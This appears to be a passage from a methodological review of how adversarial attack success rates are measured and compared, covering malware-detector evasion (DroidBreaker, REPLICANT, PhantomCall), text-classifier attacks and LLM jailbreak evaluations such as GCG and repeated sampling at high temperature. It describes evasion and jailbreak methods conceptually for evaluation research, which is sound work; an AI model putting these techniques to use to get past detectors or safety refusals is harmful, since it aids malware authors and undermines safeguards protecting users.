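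In transplanting, the attacker copies a working piece of a benign app, along with everything it depends on, into the malware. The added code is realistic because it comes from a real app, but it brings many side effects and may conflict with the rest of the program.

Both of these approaches add features. To remove existing features, an attacker has to rename or obfuscate parts of the malware, for instance by encrypting the web addresses inside it. This is riskier because it affects code the malware needs. ADE, an Android attack published in 2020, changed the names of some components in the code that used them but not the names of the components themselves, so the apps crashed when they tried to use components that did not exist.

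An attack can also seem to work for reasons unrelated to its intended changes. Anyone who modifies an Android app has to sign it again, which alters the file even if nothing else has changed. Scano and colleagues measured the effect of re-signing separately on VirusTotal. On average, 27% of its antivirus products flagged the original malware, 22% flagged the same apps with only a new signature, and 13% flagged DroidBreaker's versions. The new signature therefore accounted for 5 points of the 14-point drop in detection, all of which a test without this control would have credited to the attack.

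### Capability set and strategy

Most new malware attacks introduce both a new capability set and a new strategy. If such an attack beats an older one, the reason may be a better way to choose changes or a better set of changes to choose from. McFadden and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse the two. Yoo and colleagues made a similar complaint about text attacks, where the choice of search space often mattered more than the search method.

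To isolate the effect of strategy, McFadden and colleagues gave nearly all the attacks they compared the same capability set, made up of pieces of code that earlier researchers had taken from benign Android apps. They tested seven detectors, each trained on three feature spaces: Drebin's, an enriched version called APIGraph, and a small one called RAMDA with only 379 features. The number of usable pieces ranged from 1,739 for RAMDA to 4,804 for APIGraph. Every attacker could make up to 20 queries per app and received only labels from the target. An attacker that needed more, such as scores, had to use a surrogate.

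The paper's own attack, REPLICANT, learns its strategy by trial and error on the surrogate. At each step, it either makes another change to the app or submits the app to the detector. During training, it receives a large reward for evasion and a small penalty for each change and each failed query. It then applies what it has learned to new apps and detectors, whereas older attacks start a new search for every app.

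The table gives the average results. In the matched setting, the surrogate and the target have the same design and features but different training data. The other columns cover all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, most of which differ in design, features or training year.

| Attack | Success, matched | Success, all pairings | Queries per app, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
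| Attack by Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

REPLICANT did best, but random choice (last row) still evaded detection 59.4% of the time, using the same capability set with rules that blocked useless or conflicting changes. That is about three-quarters of REPLICANT's rate and close to the rates of two published attacks. Most of the success in this test therefore came from the capability set. However, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid were at a disadvantage because they were designed to use the target's scores and here had only the surrogate's. They might easily beat random choice in the conditions they were designed for.

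AdvDroidZero was also the one exception to the shared capability set. Its search does not cope well with thousands of options, so McFadden and colleagues gave it a smaller set of 662 changes, modelled on the original paper. They ran a separate test to see how much this mattered, using Drebin features and matched surrogates:

| Attack | 662 changes | Full capability set |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 51.8% | 34.7% |
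| REPLICANT | 76.6% | 95.5% |

A paper that gave each attack its preferred set would report 95.5% against 51.8%, a gap of 43.7 points. With 662 changes each, the gap is 24.8 points, so more than two-fifths of the apparent advantage came from the capability set. With the full set for both, the gap grows to 60.8 points. The advantage of one strategy over another therefore depends on the capability set, and a fair comparison should cover more than one.

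PhantomCall's results on Windows also show how much the capability set can matter. MalGuise, an earlier attack that does not add functions to the call graph, succeeded less than 2% of the time against a detector that uses only that graph. PhantomCall, which adds functions, succeeded against the same detector 97.4% of the time with the threshold at a 0.1% false positive rate and 85.0% at 1%. Those results came from a simple greedy search. Two more elaborate searches with the same kind of changes did worse, at about 89% and 64.5%.

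Defenders can be misled in the same way, because a defence that looks nearly complete may only recognise the changes included in its training. McFadden and colleagues used adversarial training, which retrains detectors on altered malware, but included only half of the capability set. A white-box version of REPLICANT succeeded against these detectors 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when given the full set.

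McFadden and colleagues describe their study as the largest of its kind, with 379,680 attack evaluations. Each evaluation is one experimental combination, tested on a whole set of malicious apps. For example, ten attacks on 1,764 pairings, with two versions of the dataset and ten random seeds, make 352,800 evaluations. The study's breadth makes its ranking of strategies more trustworthy than one from a single detector.

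The success rates themselves need more caution, because McFadden and colleagues worked out beforehand how each piece of code changes the feature vector and ran the evaluation on vectors. They reason that code from real apps can be transplanted in practice and that adding it leaves the malware's behaviour unchanged, but only running the altered apps would show whether this is true.

### What happened when researchers ran the apps

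Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and concluded that none had properly tested whether the altered malware still worked. Some researchers checked only that they could repackage or install the app. Others launched it and looked for crashes, often by hand and on a few samples. These checks miss many failures because malware often works in the background. An app can open normally and show its usual screens after its malicious part has stopped working.

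Their own test compares the altered app with the original on a real phone. Software performs the same sequence of actions in both apps for four minutes and records crashes and calls to a chosen list of sensitive system functions, such as those for storage and networking. The altered app passes if it has no fatal errors, does not run the code that the attack meant to leave unused, and calls every listed function that the original called.

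| Attack | Passed installation test | Ran without crashing | Passed comparison of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker, white-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, published samples | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
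| DroidBreaker, black-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

ADE is the clearest example of why the choice of test matters. All its samples installed, 40% ran without crashing, and 16% made the same calls as the originals. A paper that tested only installation could have reported a functional rate of 100%. Morris and colleagues found a similar problem with text, where TextFooler's success rate fell sharply once its output had to keep its meaning.

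The count for the repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack is uncertain. The results table in *DroidBreaker* lists 32 of 50 apps (64%) as passing the comparison, but the text gives 38 (76%). Both are well below DroidBreaker's 92%.

Scano and colleagues also had a rival attack of their own and designed the test themselves. They tried to make it fair by contacting Pierazzi and colleagues, testing several software versions and repairing two faults in the code. When ADE produced no working apps from their data, they used samples that ADE's developers had published. Even so, they found that the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues was sensitive to the versions of the Android tools it used, so some of the failures may be due to old research code and not to the idea of transplanting. The results are strong evidence about the software that other researchers can download, but weaker evidence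 about what a skilled attacker could do with the same method.

DroidBreaker's own four failures show that the test is imperfect too. Two of the apps broke even when Scano and colleagues unpacked and repacked them without any changes. For the other two, the recording software could not capture all the calls. Scano and colleagues reasonably don't blame their attack for any of the four, but the same faults may explain some of the rival attacks' failures, which have no such case-by-case explanation.

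### Correcting the success rate

An altered app that evades the detector but no longer works is useless to an attacker, so Scano and colleagues multiplied each black-box success rate by the attack's average functional rate. With 40 queries per app, AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin 84% of the time on the APG dataset, which the correction reduced to 48%. (Multiplying 84% by the functional rate of 28/50 gives 47%. The 28 is an average over two datasets, so rounding probably explains the difference.) Under the same conditions, DroidBreaker's rate fell from 94% to 86%.

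Multiplying two averages is only a rough correction because it assumes that altered apps are equally likely to work whether or not they evade the detector. An app that needs many changes to evade the detector may also be more likely to break. If 84% of all attacked apps evade detection and 56% of all attacked apps work, the share that do both could be anywhere from 40% to 56%. The functional rate also comes from a sample of apps attacked against several detectors, so it may not hold for Drebin. And because the sample has only 50 apps, AdvDroidZero's true functional rate could be between about 42% and 69% from sampling error alone.

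The corrected success rate for AdvDroidZero may still be too high. A third of its 100 apps failed the installation test, so a random sample of 50 should have included only about 33 that could run. But 42 of the 50 apps in the next stage ran without crashing, so those 50 probably came mainly from the apps that had already passed. In that case, the overall functional rate would be nearer to 66% × 56%, or 37%, and the corrected success rate would be about 31%.

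The dataset affected AdvDroidZero's success rate even more than the functionality correction, which cut its rate against Drebin by 36 points. Its mean success at 40 queries fell by 53 points, from 84% on APG, whose test apps date from 2018, to 31% on ELSA, a public competition dataset with test apps from 2020 to 2022. DroidBreaker's mean fell only from 96% to 92%.

The reason for AdvDroidZero's fall is unclear. An app counted as malware in APG if more than 4 antivirus products flagged it, and in ELSA if more than 10 did. Stricter labels alone probably don't explain the fall, because attacks became more successful when McFadden and colleagues raised their own requirement from two products to four. REPLICANT's mean rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The apps' age and the detectors trained on them are other possible causes.

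### Why "still works" is hard to measure

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Digregorio and colleagues point out that such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Researchers can sometimes prove that two particular programs behave the same way, but when they alter thousands of malicious files, they have to rely on running them to check.

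Unaltered malware can behave differently from one run to the next. Its behaviour may depend on the network, the other programs running, or how the operating system divides up processor time. Some malware also makes random choices or lies dormant for a while. An altered program might therefore make different calls from the original even though the attack has broken nothing.

Digregorio and colleagues tried to allow for this by running each original and each altered program five times in a sandbox. Let $B_1, \dots, B_5$ be the sets of system calls, with their parameters, from the original's runs, and $B'_1, \dots, B'_5$ the sets from the altered program's runs. The altered program passes if

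$$B_1 \cap \dots \cap B_5 \;\subseteq\; B'_1 \cup \dots \cup B'_5.$$

An altered program counts as keeping its behaviour if everything the original did in every run appears in at least one run of the altered program. By this test, 89% of the altered programs kept their behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues call this figure a lower bound because chance differences between runs may have caused some of the failures.

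The test can also pass programs that no longer work properly. Suppose the original opens a file in all five runs but contacts its controller's server in only four, because the network failed once. The test then requires only that the altered program open the file. A program that can no longer contact the server would pass, and so would one that opens the file in one run and crashes in the other four. The true rate could therefore be lower or higher than 89%.

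Digregorio and colleagues defined evasion more strictly, counting a success only if the altered malware, when run again, produced behaviour that the detector labelled benign. The paper's headline success rate of up to 99% comes from a favourable group, in which 72 of 73 runs evaded the detector. In the broadest group, the same method succeeded in 806 of 1,414 runs, or 57%.

*PhantomCall* reports that between 86% and 97% of the evasive programs tested in a sandbox kept their malicious behaviour, depending on the detector and threshold. Because this rate covers only programs that had already evaded the detector, multiplying it by the attack success rate gives the share of malware that both evades and works, provided the tested programs are typical of the evasive ones. Using an average over all altered programs would also require assuming that evading the detector and still working are unrelated.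 The best version of the attack succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time, so the share would be at least about 73%, the product of the lowest rates in the two ranges.

However the two versions are compared, a test records only what happens while it runs. Scano and colleagues watched each app for four minutes, and Digregorio and colleagues gave each program up to five. Malware that waits longer than that, or that needs a command from a server that has since shut down, may do nothing harmful in either the original or the altered version. The two versions then match, and the altered program passes whether or not it still works. Some malware also does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox or an emulated phone, which is one reason Scano and colleagues used a real phone. For their evasion tests on altered programs, Digregorio and colleagues left out malware whose recorded behaviour was too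 short.

DroidBreaker's 92%, Tarallo's 89% and PhantomCall's 86% to 97% are not directly comparable, because they come from tests of different strictness on different kinds of program. A useful control would be to run each unaltered program twice and compare the two runs under each test. If 8% of unaltered apps failed Scano and colleagues' comparison, a score of 92% would mean that the attack had probably broken nothing.

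## What a success rate measures and when two can be compared

Most attack papers lead with an attack success rate (ASR), which readers compare across papers, but the term refers to several different quantities. Even papers that use the same formula may allow attackers different numbers of tries or judge success by checks that fail in different ways.

### The main metrics

Suppose a test set has $N$ inputs, and $R$ is the set of those that the target model $F$ labels correctly before any attack. Clean accuracy is $\text{Acc} = |R|/N$. The attack turns each input $x_i$ in $R$, whose true label is $y_i$, into $x'_i$, or leaves it unchanged if it finds nothing that works. The usual definition of the attack success rate is

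$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{i \in R : F(x'_i) \neq y_i\}|}{|R|},$$

where $x'_i$ must also meet the constraints. Accuracy under attack (AUA) divides by the whole test set instead:

$$\text{AUA} = \frac{|\{i \in R : F(x'_i) = y_i\}|}{N} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that attack success rate (ASR) isolates the effect of the attack, while accuracy under attack also depends on how many mistakes the model makes without one.

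The performance drop rate is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUA}}{\text{Acc}}.$$

Substituting the formula for AUA gives PDR = ASR, so a paper that reports both for a classifier usually reports the same number twice. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested a sentiment classifier whose accuracy fell from 93.36% to 6.59% under TextFooler. The drop rate is $1 - 6.59/93.36 = 92.94\%$, which equals the ASR they report. PDR and ASR differ if the attack also alters inputs that the model already got wrong, or if the researchers measure performance by a metric other than accuracy.

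ASR and accuracy under attack can rank two models in opposite orders. In another of Wang and Lin's tests, on multiple-choice questions, an undefended model's accuracy fell from 59.87% to 48.24%, an ASR of 19.43%. With a defence called TAVAT, accuracy fell from 60.81% to 48.51%, an ASR of 20.22%. The defence slightly improved accuracy under attack but slightly worsened ASR. The difference in accuracy under attack is about three questions out of 1,221, so neither ranking means much in this test. The same reversal can happen with larger differences.

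Mean queries is usually an average over the set $S$ of successful attacks, where $q_i$ is the number of queries that attack $i$ used:

$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} q_i.$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 inputs with 20 queries each and fails on 50 others after reaching a cap of 200. The mean query count is 20 over successes and 110 over all inputs, and the attacker has used 220 queries per success. A higher mean over successes does not always mean a more robust model, because a defence that stops all the attacks needing many queries but none of those needing few will lower that mean.

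The size of the change has its own measures. If an attack only swaps words, so that the original and altered texts both have $L$ words, the share of words changed is

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[w_j \neq w'_j],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if word $j$ differs and 0 if it doesn't. An attack that inserts or deletes words needs a different formula, because the words no longer line up. Programs have the same difficulty. If an attack appends 50 kilobytes to a 100-kilobyte file, it has changed none of the original bytes, the file has grown by 50%, and a third of the new file comes from the attacker. Papers could truthfully report any of these as the share of bytes changed. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) treats growth in file size as part of the cost of evasion, and compares attacks by how far they lower a detector's score for each unit of growth.

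For malware detectors, the basic measure is the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). The researchers find the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ at which the detector flags a share $\alpha$ of benign files, such as 1%, and then count the malicious files whose score $s$ reaches it:

$$\text{DR}_\alpha = \frac{|\{\text{malicious } x : s(x) \geq \tau_\alpha\}|}{|\{\text{malicious } x\}|}.$$

Using the altered files in place of the originals gives the detection rate under attack.

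When two attacks both reach 100% ASR, they can be ranked only by the time or other resources they use. *PhantomCall* reports successes per hour as well as ASR. Against MalConv with its threshold set at a 0.1% FPR, the paper's greedy attack and the older MalGuise both succeeded on every file, but the greedy attack produced 1,234 successes per hour and MalGuise produced 649.

### One run, several success rates

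Suppose researchers attack a detector with 1,000 malicious programs. The detector catches 900 of them before the attack. The attack hides 450 of those 900, and 360 of the 450 still work.

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Files hidden, out of those detected before | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Files missed after the attack, out of all files | (100 + 450) / 1,000 | 55% |
| Files hidden that still work, out of those detected before | 360 / 900 | 40% |

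The 50% figure is the ASR as defined above, and it measures the attack's effect on files the detector would otherwise catch. The 55% figure is the share of malware that would get past the detector if attackers altered all of it, but it counts as successes 100 files that the detector missed anyway. Against a detector that catches only 100 of the 1,000 files, an attack that does nothing would score 90% by this method. The 40% figure is the best estimate of the danger the attack adds, if the test of whether programs work is reliable.

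Some papers define the rate differently. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* divides the number of successful adversarial samples by the number of files submitted to the classifier. For this run, that gives 45% if the 100 files the classifier missed from the start do not count as successes, and 55% if they do.

The set of detected files also changes with the threshold. *PhantomCall* attacked only files that the detector flagged. MalConv flagged 3,662 files at a 1% FPR but only 559 at 0.1%, where the attack's success rate was 100%. At the stricter threshold, MalConv had apparently missed thousands of files without any attack, and the ASR leaves these out.

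The choice of detector can even affect how many adversarial files an attack produces. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* found that the tool Pesidious generated many samples partly because its built-in classifier flagged many more of the source files than the EMBER detector did, so Pesidious had more files to work on.

Adjusting for broken files can also introduce errors. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports a raw ASR of 29.3% and that 92.4% of files passed its checks. Multiplying the two gives 27.1%, and the paper lists 27.0% as the rate with function preserved. It then gives an "overall success" of 24.9%, which is close to the result of multiplying by 92.4% again. The same double multiplication reproduces all five rows of results to within about 0.1 percentage points, so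 the paper seems to have subtracted the broken files twice and made its defence look about two percentage points better. Its checks also only examine a file's structure, which is weaker evidence that the file still works than running it.

### How repeated tries raise the rate

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

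$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An attack with a 20% chance of success per try has a $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A paper could report either figure, and a rival attack limited to one try would look weak compared with the 89%.

The 89% assumes that every input has the same 20% chance. An average of 20% can also arise in other ways:

| Chance of success per try | Average for one try | At least one success in ten tries |
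|---|---|---|
| 20% for every input | 20% | 89% |
| 40% for half the inputs, 0% for the rest | 20% | 50% |
| 100% for a fifth of the inputs, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% |

So nobody can convert a one-try rate into a ten-try rate without results for each input. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, gives an estimator for researchers who have them. If an input succeeded in $c$ of $n$ recorded tries, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is estimated by

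$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ recorded tries that contain a success. With one success in five tries, four of the ten possible pairs contain it, so the estimate for two tries is 40%. Averaging over inputs gives the rate for the whole test set.

A success rate is similarly ambiguous when an attack has several versions. If two ways of altering a file each succeed on 40% of files, but never on the same ones, the success rate is 40% for either version alone and 80% for an attacker who may try both.

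### A success rate as an estimate

The most thorough account of when two rates can be compared comes from research on jailbreaks of language models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) begins with a hypothetical test in which a new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. The new jailbreak succeeded more often in that test, but the researchers who ran it would usually want to claim that the new jailbreak is better, and that claim goes beyond the prompts they used.

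They compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. The doctors care about future patients, so they use the two percentages to estimate survival rates in a wider population. Statisticians call the quantity they want to know the estimand and the number they get from the study the estimate. If one group's figure were for two-year survival and the other's for three-year survival, the comparison would be unfair however many patients were in the trial, because the estimands would differ.

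For a jailbreak, the estimand is the probability of success under a threat model with three parts:

- **The success criterion** $s$, which gives the correct verdict on whether an answer counts as a success.
- **The goal distribution** $\mathcal{D}$, the population of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent.
- **The conditions** $\mathcal{C}$, including the attacker's access, resources and number of tries.

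For a single try on a model $L$, where the attack turns a request $P$ into $\tau(P)$, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(L(\tau(P)); P) = 1 \,\big].$$

Researchers can't observe any of this directly, so they use a finite list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge $J$, which may be a person or another model, in place of $s$.

Chouldechova and colleagues then set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing, unlike two-year and three-year survival. Measurement validity requires that each success rate accurately measure its own estimand. Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee this. If a developer adds a benchmark's questions to a model's training data between two tests, the second test no longer measures the same thing, even though the benchmark is unchanged.

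### The repeated-sampling experiment

Their main example is Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of two attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request when added after it. Huang and colleagues' method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. On a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

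But GCG had only one answer per request. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers per request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one. If each answer had only a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore estimate different quantities, and the comparison fails the first condition.

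To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. One setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of words is. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and even a 5% chance per answer gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 49. On the seven-billion-parameter model, the single-answer rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings seem to have had some effect there beyond that of drawing many answers.

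Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks beat simple repetition. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaks, counting a success if any of about 50 tries worked, but their baseline was a single answer to the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request, at a high temperature. On the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the unaltered requests then succeeded 83% of the time. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so by Chouldechova and colleagues' own standard the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. The result is still a good reason to doubt any jailbreak whose developers have not compared it with repetition.

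### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can wrongly reject real successes and wrongly accept failures. Let TPR be the share of real successes that it accepts and FPR the share of failures that it accepts. (This is the judge's false positive rate, which has nothing to do with a malware detector's.) For single tries, the expected success rate is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

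In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success probability of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the expected success rates are 46% and 60%. The formula gives these values if the judge accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. The models are equally vulnerable, and the whole gap comes from the judge. If researchers know both error rates, they can recover the true value by rearranging the formula:

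$$\alpha = \frac{E[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

In practice, changing the judge has reversed the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which success rates were 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Repeated tries give the judge more chances to count a failure as a success. A judge that accepts 5% of failures will accept at least one of ten failures about 40% of the time, if its errors are independent. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 outputs that a judge model had accepted. They agreed with 59% of its verdicts on single outputs, and with 54% where only one of several outputs had passed. If only 59% of accepted outputs were real successes, a reported success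 rate of 50% would fall to about 30%.

The choice of prompts can also make a success rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had listed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven, and be allowed in two. A high success rate on such a list doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

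### Applying the two conditions to text and malware

The three parts of the threat model carry over to classifiers fairly well:

| Part | Synonym attack on a text classifier | Attack on a malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The label is wrong, and a reader would still give the original label | The label is "benign", and the program still does its damage |
| What researchers use as the judge | The model's label, plus automatic checks on meaning and grammar | The detector's label, plus a test run or a check of the file |
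| Goal distribution | Texts that attackers want the classifier to get wrong | Malicious programs that attackers want to get past the detector |
| Conditions | Access, permitted replacements, queries | Access, capability set, queries |

Under the first condition, TextFooler and GeneticAttack were not comparable in their original papers because they allowed different replacements. The second condition applies to the fall in TextFooler's success rate when Morris and colleagues matched its checks to human judgement. If the criterion was always that readers should find the meaning unchanged, the original rate measured it poorly. If the criterion was only that a similarity score should pass a threshold, the original rate was accurate but measured something of little interest. When a paper doesn't state its criterion, readers can't tell which of these problems it has.

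In malware research, a faulty test of whether a program still works causes the same problem as a faulty judge in jailbreak research. For example, an installation test inflates the success rates of attacks that damage programs in ways it cannot detect, as Scano and colleagues' results showed. In both fields, researchers need error rates for each kind of attack, not only an overall rate.

The jailbreak analysis only partly applies to attacks on classifiers. A judge has to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, whereas a classifier's label can be recorded directly. For classifiers, only the validity of the altered input needs judging, so the error formula applies only to inputs that have already changed the label.

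Text attacks also use their automatic checks during the search, and when a check rejects one replacement, the attack tries another. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of bad replacements and the attack tries 20 of them, the check will accept at least one 64% of the time, assuming independent errors. A check's error rate on ordinary paraphrases therefore understates how often an attack will get a bad replacement past it. Malware researchers more often run their tests after the search has finished, which avoids this problem.

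A language model can give a new answer each time it receives the same request, but most text classifiers and static malware detectors return the same score for the same input. An attacker therefore gains nothing by resubmitting an input and has to alter it. A search that tests 77 versions of a review and succeeds if any of them works is a "best of 77" attack. For classifiers, matching the number of tries therefore means matching the query budget and the number of restarts allowed in a random search. Choosing permitted changes at random is the counterpart of repeating an unaltered request to a language model. McFadden and colleagues did this with surprisingly good results.

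For text, the goal distribution is probably the weakest part of the analogy. Malware datasets at least contain programs written to do harm. Many text attacks use film reviews, and it is hard to say which population of attacks a sample of them represents. Success rates on these reviews can show which of two methods fools a classifier more often, but they are poor estimates of any real risk.

### Sampling error

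Even a valid rate is uncertain if it comes from few inputs. The Wilson interval, which *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses for its results on attack and defence contests, gives a range of plausible values for a proportion. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate over $N$ independent trials, the ends of the interval are the two values of $p$ that solve

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 = \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{N},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. When 46 of 50 altered apps still work, as with DroidBreaker, the observed rate is 92% and the interval runs from about 81% to 97%. For AdvDroidZero's 28 of 50, it runs from about 42% to 69%.

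These two intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence of a real difference. But overlapping intervals don't show that two rates are equal. If one attack succeeds on 900 of 1,000 files and another on 870 of a separate 1,000, the intervals are 88% to 92% and 85% to 89%. They overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. When both attacks run on the same files, it is better to compare them using only the files where one succeeded and the other failed.

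The formula also assumes that each input is a separate piece of evidence. Malware comes in families whose members share code, so an attack that works on one will often work on its relatives. The standard correction divides the number of files by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. With 1,000 files from 40 families of 25, and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test then has about as much information as 294 unrelated files, and its intervals should be nearly twice as wide.

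A confidence interval does not correct for a bad judge or a mismatched comparison. Testing a million files would make the interval very narrow, but the success rate would still measure the wrong quantity.

### Rare successes and clean results

Sometimes an attack fails on every input, and a developer presents the result as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a result is worth. Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses, and Kaur's subject is the testing of language models, but the arithmetic applies to any independent trials. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$:

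| True success rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

Observing no successes in 520 trials is strong evidence against a success rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who conclude that such tests are nearly worthless, and recommends reporting an upper bound. After no successes in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. The bound is 0.57% for 520 trials and 0.14% for 2,100. For an attack that fails on all 50 of its test files, the bound is 5.8%, so up to about 5,800 of every 100,000 altered files could still get through.

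Comparing two low success rates takes many more trials than putting a bound on one. Kaur calculates that a test would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%.

Published malware attacks usually succeed far too often for this to matter, but it does matter for false alarms, which are rare by design. *PhantomCall* set one detector's thresholds with 7,886 benign files, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about eight files. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.05% to 0.2%. If two detectors each have a reported FPR of 0.1% on that evidence, their true FPRs could differ by a factor of four, which would also affect how hard they are to evade.

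Kaur also warns against miscounting trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. Similarly, a search that submits 20 versions of one program is one trial on that program. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five answers to each prompt. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt, but not the rate per answer, which is what a user would experience.

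An attack with a high success rate may also be a poor test of whether a detector is strong. Suppose an attack beats 90% of weak detectors and 10% of strong ones. A strong detector is then nine times as likely as a weak one to withstand it. If the attack beats 90% of weak detectors and 85% of strong ones, a strong detector is only 1.5 times as likely to withstand it. Kaur concludes that researchers should measure how well an attack separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and that the success rate alone doesn't show this. For classifiers, that means running each attack on some models known to be weak and others known to be strong. Such models are hard to find, because researchers mostly learn which detectors are strong by attacking them.

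### What has to match

ASR is suitable for comparing attacks on one target. It is less suitable for comparing targets, because each target labels a different set of inputs correctly, so the rates have different denominators. Accuracy under attack, or the detection rate at a fixed FPR, avoids this problem by using the same inputs for every target.

| What must match | Two attacks on one target | Two targets under attack |
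|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The same label change and the same standard for valid inputs | The same |
| Inputs | The same originals, or random samples from one source | The same originals, including those that either target gets wrong |
| Counting rule | The same denominator, and the same treatment of broken files | Accuracy before and under attack, over all inputs |
| Threshold | The same | Each set to the same FPR on the same benign files |
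| Attacker's access | The same, including surrogates and training data | The same |
| Permitted changes | The same, preferably tested with more than one set | The same |
| Budget | The same limits on queries, time and restarts for each input | The same, with the attack adapted to each target |
| Rule for several tries | The same number of tries, and the same rule for combining them | The same |
| Validity check | The same check, with its error rates for each attack | The same check, with its error rates for each target |
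| Uncertainty | The same unit of trial, with an interval that allows for related inputs | The same |

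## Datasets, target models and the passage of time

Two attacks can be tested under the same protocol but on different files and against different models. Four teams that surveyed the field between 2019 and 2021 encountered this problem when they compared published attacks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, found text attacks difficult to compare because researchers used different datasets, but did compare a few that shared one. Huq and Pervin made the same complaint a year later. The seven papers they list on attacking text classifiers used nine datasets, from film reviews to the Enron emails. For malware, Park and Yener noted that every attack in their survey had a high reported evasion rate, but the attacks had no dataset or detector in common, so they could not be ranked fairly. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial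 Attacks for Malware Analysis*, called comparison impossible and added that most researchers had assumed unlimited access to the model, favourable data and weak detectors.

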